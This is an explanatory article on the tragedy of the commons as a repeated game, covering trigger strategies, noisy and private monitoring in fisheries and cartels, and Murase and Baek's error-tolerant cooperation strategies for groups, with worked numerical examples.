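# The tragedy of the commons in repeated games with noise and mistaken perception

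## The commons as a repeated game, and where errors enter

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by people who would all be better off if everyone used less. Fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater are the usual examples. The ecologist Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the phrase famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of the loss of 1. He therefore keeps adding animals, as does every other herdsman, until overgrazing ruins the pasture.

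Economists had a version of the argument before Hardin. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed the troubles of fisheries to the sea's failure to yield economic rent, meaning that the catch is worth no more than it costs to catch. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, reconstruct the reasoning. A newcomer considers the average catch per boat rather than what one more boat adds to the total, so boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers its cost.

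In Gordon's equations, the fish population P falls as the catch L rises (P = a − bL), the catch depends on fishing effort E and on the population (L = cEP), and each unit of effort costs q. If the first unit of effort on an untouched stock brings in four times its cost, open access raises effort to three times the level that maximizes rent. Compared with that level, the tripled effort catches only 50% more fish, leaves half as many in the water, and earns no rent.

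Gordon blamed the absence of ownership. Karpoff (2021) faults Hardin for instead blaming free will in a finite world, and prefers the older literature on property rights, to which Gordon belongs. According to Faysse's survey *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons* (2005), Hardin also denied that users could design and carry out their own rules. But Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world as evidence against the presumption that governments always protect such resources better than users do. One reason users can do well may be that people who fish the same water every year can respond to one year's overfishing the next.

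### Restraint as a contribution

Game theorists often study that possibility with a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund. A fishery looks like the reverse, because players take fish instead of contributing.

Pure public goods, such as street lighting, and common-pool resources, such as fisheries, are both hard to fence off. They differ in what economists call rivalry. A fish that one boat lands is no longer there for other boats to catch, whereas one person's use of street lighting leaves just as much for everyone else.

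Public goods and commons nevertheless create similar incentives. Someone who pays to maintain a public good bears the full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. In the same way, a fisher who leaves a fish in the water gives up the whole fish, while the benefit of a larger stock is shared with every other boat. Faysse treats underinvestment in a shared good and overuse of a shared resource as two forms of the same "1/n" problem, named after the small share of the consequences that the decision-maker bears.

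Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, made the equivalence exact. In their Provision game, each of four players holds 20 tokens and contributes some number c to a group project, which multiplies all contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally. In their Maintenance game the project already holds 80 tokens, and each player withdraws some number w, up to 20. The payoffs are:

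- Provision: 20 − c + 0.4 × (sum of all contributions)
- Maintenance: w + 0.4 × (80 − sum of all withdrawals)

Substituting w = 20 − c into the Maintenance payoff gives the Provision payoff, so leaving a token in place has the same effect on payoffs as contributing one.

However, people do not treat the two games quite alike. When Gächter and colleagues had separate groups of online participants play each game once, people contributed 52% of their tokens in Provision but left only 39% in place in Maintenance. Maintenance also produced more free riders and fewer conditional cooperators, the people who give more when others give more. A contribution experiment therefore probably overstates the restraint the same people would show at a real fishery.

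Rivalry limits the analogy in a different way. In *The Role of Rivalry. Public Goods versus Common-Pool Resources*, Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) argue that rivalry prevents any single game structure from representing both public goods and common-pool resources. The published version, Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud's *The Role of Rivalry* (2006), calls the degree of rivalry the fundamental difference between them. The objection has some force, because a withdrawal in the token game reduces the other players' payoffs by the same amount however many tokens have already been taken. In Gordon's fishery, each extra boat lowers the average catch, so the temptation to send another changes as more boats arrive. The token game captures the conflict of interest, but a question about a stock that shrinks and recovers needs a model that includes the stock.

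### The payoffs, once and repeatedly

Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, use about the simplest public goods game there is. Each of n players holds one token and either contributes it or keeps it. The contributed tokens grow by a multiplier r, and all n players share the result equally, whether they contributed or not. If k players contribute:

- a contributor earns rk/n
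- a free rider earns 1 + rk/n

The multiplier r lies between 1 and n, so each contributed token returns more than one token to the group but only r/n of a token to the contributor. A player therefore earns 1 − r/n more by keeping a token, whatever the others do. With three players and a multiplier of 2, the payoffs are as follows.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
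|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 3 |

If all three players contribute, each earns 2. A player who free rides while the other two contribute earns 2.33, so all three have an incentive to free ride. If they all do, each earns 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium of the game played once, meaning the only outcome in which no player can gain by changing their own move alone.

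Repetition helps only if the players cannot foresee a last round. If they can, everyone free rides in that round because there is no later cooperation to preserve. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Faysse cites the folk theorem, according to which players in a game with no end, or no foreseeable end, can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff from general free riding.

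The harshest way to do so is permanent retaliation: contribute until somebody fails to, then never contribute again. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. A player who goes on contributing earns 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A player who free rides earns 2.33 now and 1 in every round after that. Contributing is at least as good when

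2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.33 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.25.

This condition is easy to meet. The players would still have reason to contribute if the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round. In general, the discount factor must be at least (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), which is 0.44 for ten players with the same multiplier.

### What one mistake does

All of this assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that each player accidentally makes the wrong move in 5% of rounds, and that everyone sees the move. The probability that three players all make the right move is 0.95³, or 0.857, so each round has a 14.3% chance of at least one slip. The first slip comes after about 7 rounds on average. With ten players, the chance per round is 40%, and cooperation lasts about 2.5 rounds on average. After the first slip, no player intends to contribute again.

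Including slips in the three-player calculation raises the required discount factor only from 0.25 to about 0.30, so patient players still want to follow the rule. But at a discount factor of 0.95, following it gives them about 27% of the gain they would get if everyone kept cooperating after each slip. A group that always kept cooperating, however, would have no defence against a deliberate free rider, whose move looks exactly like a slip.

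The obvious repair is to retaliate for a shorter time. Tit-for-tat, a rule for two players, does this by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Under win-stay lose-shift, a player instead repeats their own last move if it earned a good payoff and changes it if it did not. In an example with two players, Ann and Ben, and a multiplier of 1.5, each earns 1.5 when both contribute and 1 when neither does. When only one contributes, that player earns 0.75 and the free rider earns 1.75. In round 2, Ann fails to contribute by mistake.

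| Round | Tit-for-tat: Ann, Ben | Win-stay lose-shift: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | contributes, contributes | contributes, contributes |
| 2 | keeps (slip), contributes | keeps (slip), contributes |
| 3 | contributes, keeps | keeps, keeps |
| 4 | keeps, contributes | contributes, contributes |
| 5 | contributes, keeps | contributes, contributes |

Under tit-for-tat, Ben responds to Ann's slip by free riding in round 3, just as Ann goes back to contributing. Ann then retaliates in round 4. They keep taking turns free riding, averaging 1.25 each per round instead of 1.5, until one of them slips again. That second slip is as likely to lead to mutual free riding as to restore cooperation. Over a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players contribute only half of the time, however rare their slips are. Groups fare no better. Murase and Baek note that the many-player version of tit-for-tat is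 an equilibrium only when the chance of error is exactly zero, and that one mistaken defection sets off a run of wasteful retaliation.

Win-stay lose-shift restores cooperation in two rounds. Ann earned 1.75 in the round with the slip, so she keeps her token again, while Ben earned 0.75, so he switches to keeping his. Both then earn 1, which is a poor result, so both switch to contributing.

This leniency can be exploited. If a partner never contributes, a win-stay lose-shift player still contributes in every second round, forever. The partner earns 1.75 and 1 in alternate rounds, while the win-stay lose-shift player earns 0.75 and 1. Murase and Baek raise the same objection to all-or-none, which extends the rule to groups and in its simplest form means contributing only if everybody or nobody contributed in the last round. All-or-none also deters free riding less effectively. In the three-player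 game with a multiplier of 2, a player who free rides against all-or-none players gains 0.33 now and loses 1 in a single later round, so the discount factor must be at least 0.33 instead of 0.25 to deter free riding. If the multiplier is 1.5 or less, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Some strategies recover from mistakes in groups without this weakness, but they need a longer memory.

### Five places for an error

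A wrong move that everyone can see is only one kind of error. All the kinds can occur in an office coffee fund, where colleagues put a coin in a tin for each cup they pour and the money buys the next bag of beans.

- Implementation error: a colleague means to pay, the phone rings, and the colleague hurries off with the cup while everyone watches. The move itself is wrong, and everyone sees it as it was.
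- Noisy public record: the person who keeps the tally on the wall puts a tick in the wrong row. Everyone reads the same sheet, and the sheet is wrong. Economists call this imperfect public monitoring.
- Perception error: one colleague glances across the room, misses the coin and concludes that somebody drank for free. The others saw the coin drop. The usual name is imperfect private monitoring.
- State uncertainty: the bag is opaque. A colleague who believes it is nearly full pours a third cup, and there is none left for the afternoon.
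- Message noise: somebody leaves a note asking for one cup each until Friday, and half the office finds it on Friday evening.

These errors differ in what each player knows afterwards, which strongly affects how easily a group recovers. Suppose Ann and Ben retaliate for a fixed time, as in trigger strategies for fisheries, where a false alarm can set off the punishment. A player who learns of a free ride keeps the token for two rounds, ignores what the other does meanwhile, and then starts afresh. Both contribute in round 1. In the first case, a public record wrongly lists Ann as a free rider. In the second, there is no public record, and only Ben misreads Ann's move. No further errors occur in either case.

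| Round | False public record: Ann, Ben | Private misreading by Ben: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | keeps, keeps | contributes, keeps |
| 3 | keeps, keeps | keeps, keeps |
| 4 | contributes, contributes | keeps, contributes |
| 5 | contributes, contributes | contributes, keeps |
| 6 | contributes, contributes | keeps, keeps |

Ann and Ben lose two rounds of cooperation because of the false record. Ann knows the record is false, but she also knows what Ben has read, so she can tell when the punishment will begin and end. They can therefore go through the punishment together and resume cooperating in the same round.

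Ben's misreading is private, so Ann doesn't know that anything happened in round 1. She takes his behaviour in round 2 for an unprovoked offence and starts to retaliate one round after he does, so she also finishes one round after him. When Ben returns to contributing in round 4, he sees Ann still keeping her token and takes that for a new offence. Although both follow the rule exactly, they never again contribute in the same round, and neither knows that there is a misunderstanding to clear up.

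Players can still recover from a private error. If Ann and Ben had used win-stay lose-shift, Ben's odd move in round 2 would have led both to keep their tokens in round 3 and contribute again in round 4. This recovery depends on both of them reading round 2 correctly. If players keep misreading each other, their moves can stop matching again at any time.

Errors about the resource and errors in messages can each be shared by all players or private to one. When a ministry publishes a wrong estimate of the fish stock, every skipper starts from the same wrong number, and all of them can adjust their catch together once a better estimate appears. But if one skipper misreads the sonar, the other crews don't share the error and see only a boat that takes too much.

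## A fishery where the stock is visible and the catches are not

Crews fishing the same water can often tell how many fish are left, but seldom how many each other boat has taken. In *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006) asked whether such crews can still hold one another to an agreement.

The model has at least three users, because with only two, each could subtract their own catch from the total and know what the other had taken. Everyone sees the stock at the start and end of each round, and between rounds the remaining fish breed according to a formula that everyone knows. Fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer, so below a break-even stock, catching one more fish costs more than the fish sells for. The users divide each round's profit in proportion to their catches.

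One of the examples has four users, a discount factor of 0.9 and an untouched stock of 100. A unit of fish sells for 0.05, and catching it costs 1 divided by the current stock, so the break-even stock is 20. If z units remain at the end of a round, the next round starts with z + 0.5z(1 − z/100). The users maximize their joint profit by leaving 51.3 units at the end of each round. Starting from the untouched stock, they take 48.7 in the first round and 12.5 in every later round, which is the amount that grows back. If a round starts with less than 51.3, nobody fishes until the stock has recovered. Each user's total discounted profit from this plan is 1.36.

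About 0.44 of that comes in the first round. A user who cheats by taking more than the agreed share can make 1.34 in that round alone. The most profitable way to cheat is to fish the stock down to about 14, well below break-even. Catching the last of those fish loses money, but all four users share the loss, and the cheat gets a larger share of the total profit by catching more.

### One ruinous round, then forgiveness

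At the end of that round, everyone sees a stock of 14 instead of the expected 51.3. Only overfishing can explain the gap, so somebody must have cheated. But the three honest users can't tell who it was, so any punishment has to fall on all four.

Tarui and colleagues propose a strategy with two phases. In the first, each user takes an equal share of the planned catch. If the stock ends a round lower than planned, the next round is a punishment phase in which every user overfishes and loses money. If the stock ends the punishment round at the prescribed level, the users go back to the plan. Otherwise, the punishment starts again.

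The prescribed amount of overfishing is the amount at which, for each user,

loss in the punishment round = δ × (value of returning to cooperation with the stock that is left)

The loss and the later profits cancel out, so a cheat's total payoff from the start of the punishment onward is worth zero. No credible punishment can be harsher, because a user can always stop fishing and earn zero.

In the example, the stock grows from 14 to 20 before the punishment round, and the users then fish it down to about 2, losing 0.35 each. They stop fishing for the next nine rounds while the stock recovers, so they go ten rounds without a profit. Discounted to the punishment round, their later profits are worth 0.35 to each user.

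A user gains nothing by refusing to take part in the punishment round. Staying in port avoids the loss of 0.35, but it leaves too many fish at the end of the round, so the punishment starts again and the user's future is once more worth zero.

Since a cheat has nothing to look forward to, whether cheating pays depends only on what it earns at once. The users can sustain cooperation if, at the full stock,

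value of cooperating from now on ≥ the most that a user can earn by cheating in this round

Tarui and colleagues prove that a group that passes this test at the full stock also passes it at every smaller stock above break-even. In the example, the group barely passes, with 1.357 against 1.343.

A weaker punishment would fail here, even if it never ended. In Hannesson's (1997) earlier fishery model, users respond to cheating by fishing the stock down to break-even in every later round, but they still make a small profit each time on the fish that have grown back. With the numbers above, a cheat would earn 1.34 at once and about 0.13 later, more than the 1.36 from cooperating.

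Tarui and colleagues point out that people in experiments tend to punish at once and forgive afterwards, but doubt that people would punish as harshly as the model requires. The model's growth formula is also biologically doubtful, because it lets a stock of 2 recover as reliably as a stock of 50, while a real fish population at 2% of its natural size might never recover.

### Why four users can do better than three

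The punishment also has to be unprofitable for anyone who takes part half-heartedly. If the other users' overfishing still left the fishery with a small profit, a user could take a modest catch, collect a share of that profit, and then face another punishment worth zero. The total would be above zero, so users would no longer carry out the punishment as prescribed.

A fourth user can prevent this. When Tarui and colleagues raised the growth rate in their formula from 0.5 to 0.8, the punishment was credible with four users but not with three. A user who cheats while the stock is recovering, when nobody should be fishing, reduces it to the break-even level of 20. It grows back to 32.8 by the next round, and the group then has to take almost all of it, about 32.3.

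With three users, the two who punish take 21.5 between them and make a joint profit of about 0.01, so the third can gain a little by also taking a small catch. With four users, the three who punish take 24.2 between them and lose about 0.13, so the fourth cannot profit from a catch of any size. Fast growth causes the difficulty, because it puts more fish in the water before the punishment begins.

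Three users might still cooperate under a milder punishment that leaves a cheat with some future income. The value of cooperating would then have to exceed the immediate gain from cheating plus the discounted value of that income.

In these examples, adding users beyond four makes cooperation harder, because each user's share of the cooperative profit shrinks more than the gain from one round of cheating. Tarui and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Mason and Phillips (1997), in which groups of two to five people shared a resource and the groups of three cooperated most.

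### When the stock can fall by chance

Nature is predictable in this model, so there are no false alarms. Users who follow the strategy are never punished, so the severity of the punishment does not reduce their payoffs. Tarui and colleagues leave random growth and mismeasured stocks to future work. In a real fishery, the stock is a noisy public record of the group's total catch, because disease or a cold spring can kill most of the young fish and leave the same low stock that crews would see after a season of cheating.

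Economists first studied this problem in cartels, where firms agree to sell less to keep the price up. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a rival has sold too much, or only that demand is weak. Under a trigger strategy, the firms hold back output until the price falls below a set level, compete as usual for a fixed number of rounds, and then hold back again. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even if every firm keeps to the agreement. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) explains that a longer price war gives firms less reason to cheat but wastes more of the cartel's profit.

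The same trade-off applies to a fishery with a trigger stock. Suppose each user earns 1 in a round of cooperation and 0 in a round of punishment, and the discount factor is 0.9. The chance that the stock falls below the trigger is 0.1 even if everyone cooperates, and rises to 0.5 if one user cheats. Cheating brings a one-off gain of 0.5.

Let V be the value of cooperation at the start of a cooperative round, and T the number of rounds that a punishment lasts. The users earn 1 now. With probability 0.9 they start the next round in the same position, and with probability 0.1 they first have to sit through T rounds without earnings:

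V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9ᵀ × V)

A user who cheats raises the chance of an alarm by 0.4. An alarm lowers the value of the future from V to 0.9ᵀ × V, so the expected loss from cheating is

0.9 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ) × V

Cheating doesn't pay if this loss is at least 0.5.

| Rounds of punishment | Value of cooperation | Expected loss from cheating | Deters cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.17 | 0.33 | no |
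| 2 | 8.54 | 0.58 | yes |
| 3 | 8.04 | 0.78 | yes |
| 5 | 7.31 | 1.08 | yes |
| No end | 5.26 | 1.89 | yes |

The group cannot achieve the 9.17 in the first row, because users would cheat if the punishment lasted only one round. Two rounds are enough to deter them, and cooperation is then worth 8.54, compared with 10 without noise. The group loses about 15% of the value even though nobody cheats, because a bad season triggers two rounds of punishment after every ten rounds of cooperation, on average. Five rounds of punishment would lower the value to 7.31 without preventing any more cheating, so the shortest punishment that deters cheating is best.

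The users can't recover the full 10 by ignoring every alarm, because then nothing would deter cheating. Levin gives a general version of this argument for signals that can never rule out honest behaviour.

### Choosing a better alarm

Mild punishment is best only if the alarm stays the same, but users may be able to choose how low the stock must fall before they react. Suppose a lower trigger cuts the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.01, and the chance of an alarm after cheating from 0.5 to 0.2. The users now miss most cheating, so they need four rounds of punishment instead of two, but the value of cooperation rises from 8.54 to 9.70. With the lower trigger, the value would be 9.17 even if punishment never ended.

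The lower trigger does better because it separates cheating from bad luck more clearly. It makes an alarm 20 times as likely after cheating as after honest fishing, compared with 5 times for the higher trigger. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti showed in 1986 that the best symmetric cartel agreements reserve the worst available punishment for the signals that point most strongly to cheating. Pearce, in a 1992 passage that *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces, explains that a wider set of alarms with a milder punishment is generally less efficient because of its "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior."

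*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) extended the approach to a much broader class of games. It works with the set of payoffs that players can expect from the future instead of searching through every possible strategy. A set of payoffs is "self-generating" if players can achieve each payoff in it by combining today's earnings with promised future payoffs from the same set. In the two-round example, the users support a value of 8.54 by promising themselves 8.54 after a normal season and 6.92 after an alarm. The 6.92 is credible because it is the value of two rounds without earnings followed by a return to 8.54.

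They also proved that one can find the best equilibria by considering only promises at the extremes of the set, which they call a "bang-bang" result. In the symmetric cartel, the firms therefore either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one after each round. Tarui and colleagues also rely on the worst equilibrium, but their users never reach it unless someone cheats. When the stock is random, users will sometimes go through it even if they have all behaved honestly, so a group has good reason to make its alarms rare.

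### Salmon in the northern Baltic

Laukkanen (2000), in *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Harvesting in a Stochastic Sequential Fishery*, applied the trigger strategy to two fleets that share a salmon stock. The offshore fleet fishes first, in the feeding grounds. The inshore fleet then fishes the salmon that return to the coast to spawn, and the fish it leaves produce the next generation.

The inshore fleet can see how many fish the offshore fleet has left uncaught. The offshore fleet sees only the size of the next generation, which depends on chance as well as on how many fish the inshore fleet leaves. The chance variation comes mostly from a disease called M-74. In the main version of the model, the number of young fish varies between 50% and 150% of its expected value.

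The two fleets agree on how many fish each will leave and on a trigger stock. If the stock falls below the trigger, both fish without restraint for a fixed number of years. When the agreement gives the two fleets' interests equal weight, the punishment lasts four years and has about a 0.3% chance of starting in any year of cooperation. With other weights, it lasts between 2 and 11 years, and the chance is never above 0.35%. Punishments are thus rare and fairly long, which is consistent with the cartel theory. The offshore fleet earns up to about twice as much as it would without an agreement, and the inshore fleet earns 10 to 14 times as much.

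If the trigger goes off, the offshore fleet knows that a bad year was the cause, because the agreement makes it unprofitable for the inshore fleet to overfish. The offshore fleet must punish anyway, since otherwise the inshore fleet would have no reason to hold back in future. After a false alarm, both fleets would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment, but if they expected to do that, the threat would no longer deter overfishing. Trigger strategies in general have this weakness, and Laukkanen accepts that the agreement would not survive such renegotiation. Tarui and colleagues argue that their own strategy is less vulnerable, because users have to carry out only one costly round of punishment, at a time when they are probably angry enough to do so.

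Cooperation also fails if the stock varies too much. Laukkanen found workable agreements when the number of young fish varied by up to 20% or 50% either way, but none at 60% or 80%. The inshore fleet leaves fewer fish when large natural swings hide what it does. The offshore fleet then has less to gain from restraint and does better by cheating. Laukkanen suggests this is one reason cooperation is rare in fisheries that cross borders. The model simplifies the Baltic fishery, however, and the exact point at which cooperation fails depends on its estimates of prices, costs and breeding.

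An alternative is to measure the spawning stock directly, so that neither fleet has to guess. Laukkanen finds that an agreement based on this measurement can work even when the number of young fish varies a great deal. With equal weights, measurement raises the offshore fleet's expected total profit from 554 to 585 million Finnish markka but lowers the inshore fleet's from 296 to 270 million. The inshore fleet therefore earns more when nobody can check its catch. Measurement also works only if the agreement gives the two fleets roughly equal weight. Otherwise the most profitable plan shuts one fleet out almost entirely, and that fleet would not agree without compensation.

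### Large groups

Punishing everyone on the basis of one shared signal becomes much harder as the group grows. In the model of Tarui and colleagues, a single cheat is as easy to detect among a thousand users as among four, but only because the stock doesn't vary randomly and always ends at exactly the expected level if everyone is honest.

Suppose each honest user overfishes by accident in 5% of rounds, independently of the others, and everyone sees only how many users overfished. If a group of ten starts punishing when two or more users overfish, a round in which everyone means to cooperate has a 9% chance of triggering punishment. If one user cheats, the chance rises to 37%. With the same payoffs as in the earlier example, three rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating.

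In a group of a thousand, about 50 users overfish by accident in a typical round. An alarm set to sound when at least 60 users overfish has about the same 9% chance of a false alarm, but one cheat raises the chance that it sounds to only 11%. Even permanent punishment then gives a cheat an expected loss of just 0.11, far below the gain of 0.5. No other threshold raises the loss above about 0.13.

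Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, derive general limits for groups in which each member's conduct is subject to independent noise. They measure patience as 1/(1 − δ), which equals the expected number of rounds if δ is the chance that the game continues. If the public signal does not carry more information as the group grows, the patience needed for cooperation grows at least in proportion to the number of players, so a group ten times as large needs a game that lasts at least about ten times as long. They give the level of exploitation of a common-pool resource as an example of such a signal.

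That limit applies however the group punishes. If the punishment falls on every member, the patience they need grows exponentially with the size of the group. The group could make false alarms rare by setting an extreme threshold, but one user's conduct would then almost never decide whether the threshold was crossed. Because that chance is so small, the punishment would have to be enormous to deter anyone, which is possible only if the players put great weight on the distant future. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that collective punishment cannot sustain cooperation in large groups under realistic conditions. Their game has no stock that carries over between rounds, so the exact rates may not hold for a fishery, but a single boat's effect on a noisy total would be just as hard to detect.

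Large groups that do cooperate usually keep track of individual members. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 members and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules. Checking a random sample of members can also work if this produces enough information for the size of the group. Levin explains why, using a 1994 result by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin. If the public signal allows players to distinguish one person's cheating from another's, sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to full cooperation, because they no longer have to punish everyone at once. Fishers who see only the size of the stock cannot make this distinction, because it doesn't show which boat took the missing fish.

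## Three players who sometimes make the wrong move

Players who see each other's moves know who failed to contribute, but not whether the failure was a slip. In *Seven rules*, Murase and Baek looked for a strategy that forgives slips without letting other players exploit it. They used the public goods game described above, with n players and a multiplier r. Each move has a small probability e of being a slip, or implementation error. The game never ends, and players care only about their average payoff, so they do not discount later rounds.

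Murase and Baek set three requirements:

- Efficiency: if all players use the strategy, the share of rounds in which everyone contributes approaches 100% as e approaches zero.
- Defensibility: as e approaches zero, a player using the strategy never earns less in the long run than any co-player, even if the co-players conspire.
- Distinguishability: a player using the strategy earns more than co-players who contribute unconditionally.

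The last requirement protects the group, although it looks unkind. Unconditional contributors do as well as anyone else while everybody cooperates, so their numbers can grow by chance until free riders have many people to exploit. Mistakes help to expose unconditional contributors, because players discover that nobody retaliates only when they free ride by accident. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) likewise treats mistakes as a possible support for cooperation, whereas most earlier studies stressed the harm they do.

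Efficiency and defensibility together make cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone uses the strategy and earns r per round, and then one player, Ann, switches to another strategy.

1. By defensibility, Ann earns no more than any of the others, so she earns no more than the group's average.
2. The average cannot exceed r, because the group's total is largest when everyone contributes.
3. Ann therefore earns at most r, which is what she earned before she switched.

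This proof works for every multiplier between 1 and n, so the players don't need to know exactly how much the public good is worth.

### Why three players are harder than two

A modified form of tit-for-tat already met all three requirements for two players. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2019) explains how it works. A player normally copies the other's last move, but after slipping, does the opposite of that move for a while. If Ann slips in round 1, she and Ben both keep their tokens in round 2. Ann contributes alone in round 3, which makes up for her slip, and both contribute from round 4 on.

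With a third player, Cara, this stops working. Ben and Cara both respond to Ann's slip by keeping their tokens. Ann tries to make amends, but by then Ben and Cara have each seen the other keep a token. Neither can tell whether the other is punishing Ann or has become a free rider. Defensibility requires a player to stop contributing next to a persistent free rider, so Ben and Cara go on defending themselves against each other, and Ann can do nothing to stop them.

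### The search for a strategy

A strategy with a two-round memory has to specify a move for each of the 64 histories that three players can produce. If Ann treats Ben and Cara as interchangeable, 40 distinct histories remain, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strategies. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search all of them.

To test defensibility, they mapped which histories can follow one another when Ann uses a given strategy and Ben and Cara play however they like. Ben and Cara can exploit Ann forever only by repeating a loop of histories. A strategy is therefore safe if there is no loop in which Ann earns less than Ben or less than Cara.

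Of the 1.1 trillion strategies, 3,483,008 passed this test, but none was efficient. The best 544 produced full cooperation in only about one round in eight, and 256 of these also met the third requirement.

With a memory of three rounds there are about 5 × 10⁸⁶ strategies, far too many to check, so Murase and Baek repaired the 256 partial successes instead. They worked out how two mistakes could end a group's cooperation, and changed the moves at 15 histories so that the group would return to cooperating. All 256 repaired strategies met all three requirements. More may exist, since nobody has searched the rest.

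### Why the memory must grow with the group

Murase and Baek also proved that, in groups of three or more, n players need a memory of at least n rounds. To prove this, they compared how many slips it takes to move a group out of general free riding with how many it takes to move it out of full cooperation.

Suppose all three players are free riding and Cara contributes by mistake. Ann and Ben can't start contributing in response, because each has to allow for the other never contributing. Two players have to contribute by mistake in the same round before the third can safely join them. In a group of n, at least n − 1 players have to make this mistake together, so the chance of escaping general free riding in any round is at most of the order of eⁿ⁻¹.

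If n − 1 slips were also enough to end full cooperation, the group would leave both states about equally often and spend a substantial share of its time free riding, however small e was. This happens to the 256 partial successes. Under an efficient strategy, therefore, it must take at least n slips to end cooperation. The ratio of time spent free riding to time spent cooperating is then of the order of eⁿ/eⁿ⁻¹ = e, which approaches zero as slips become rare.

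Those n − 1 slips may all be Ann's, in consecutive rounds. If her memory reaches back only n − 1 rounds, she can no longer see how the trouble began, and her co-players can take advantage of that:

1. They stop contributing while Ann still contributes, which gives them an immediate gain.
2. Ann starts keeping her token to defend herself, and everyone free rides.
3. The co-players then make the moves with which a group would forgive a member who had slipped several times in a row.
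4. Ann's memory contains nothing to distinguish this from a genuine recovery, so she plays her part and returns to full cooperation.

The co-players lose nothing relative to Ann in the last two steps, so they keep their gain and can repeat the sequence forever. With one more round of memory, Ann would see that the sequence began with everyone free riding, and could refuse to go along.

### The seven rules, and one slip from start to finish

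Murase and Baek summarize the successful strategies in seven rules:

1. Contribute if everyone contributed in the last round.
2. As an exception, if you free rode two rounds ago and nobody punished you for it, free ride again.
3. If the others did punish you, contribute.
4. Once you have punished a free rider who contributed in the meantime, contribute again.
5. If everyone was free riding and you and one other player happen to contribute together, contribute once more.
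6. If you have been the only free rider for two rounds, contribute.
7. Look one round further back, and override the other rules if the history shows that several slips have just occurred.

In nearly all other situations, the player free rides. The following table shows what happens after Ann slips in round 1, with a multiplier of 2.

| Round | Ann | Ben and Cara | Ann earns | Ben and Cara each earn |
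|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps (slip) | contribute | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | contributes | keep | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | contributes | contribute | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each player earns 3.00 over the first two rounds. The punishment has exactly cancelled Ann's advantage, so Ben and Cara can stop punishing her without asking whether she meant to free ride. If she had meant to, she would still have earned only 3.00, instead of the 4.00 she could have earned by contributing in both rounds.

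If Ben and Cara were unconditional contributors, they would not punish Ann in round 2. She would then free ride in every second round and average 2.17, while Ben and Cara would each average 1.67.

Sometimes a slip makes an ordinary player look like an unconditional contributor. Murase and Baek trace a case in which Ben slips. In round 2, Ann punishes him, but Cara, who should also punish him, contributes by mistake. Since nobody objects, Ann free rides again in round 3. Ben and Cara punish her in round 4 while she contributes, and everyone contributes in round 5.

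A full description of such a strategy has 512 entries, one for each history of three rounds. Murase and Baek showed that the simplest of these strategies needs only ten internal states, including "full trust", "despair" and one in which the player apologizes. Ten states are still a lot for people in a coffee room to keep track of, but a player could learn them.

### Friendly rivals in larger groups

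Murase and Baek later called any strategy that is both efficient and defensible a "friendly rival". In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), they counted the friendly rivals for two players. There are none with a memory of one round, 8 among the 65,536 strategies with a memory of two rounds, and about 7 trillion among the 18 quintillion with a memory of three. They singled out one that is easy to understand and named it CAPRI after its five rules: cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover, and in all other cases free ride (the I stands for "in").

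*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) extends CAPRI to groups of any size. Each player counts how many times each member of the group has free ridden since the last round of full cooperation. Those with the highest count contribute, and the others keep their tokens until the counts are equal. Every free ride saves exactly one token, so players with equal counts have earned the same amount. A single mistake leads to the same three rounds as in the table above.

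For n players, the strategy needs a memory of 2n − 1 rounds (five for three players), which is more than the minimum of n. In tests with one slip in 10,000 moves, groups of two, three and four players cooperated fully in 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.8% of rounds, respectively.

The proof concerns the limit as slips become vanishingly rare, and larger groups with ordinary error rates can be far from that limit. Ten players would each remember the last 19 rounds, or 190 moves. If each player slips 5% of the time, those moves contain 9.5 slips on average, but the strategy guarantees recovery from only nine. Once such a group is free riding, it stops only if nine members contribute by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 50 billion rounds. Murase and Baek accept that a finite error rate may limit group size, and suggest that large groups may need different rules.

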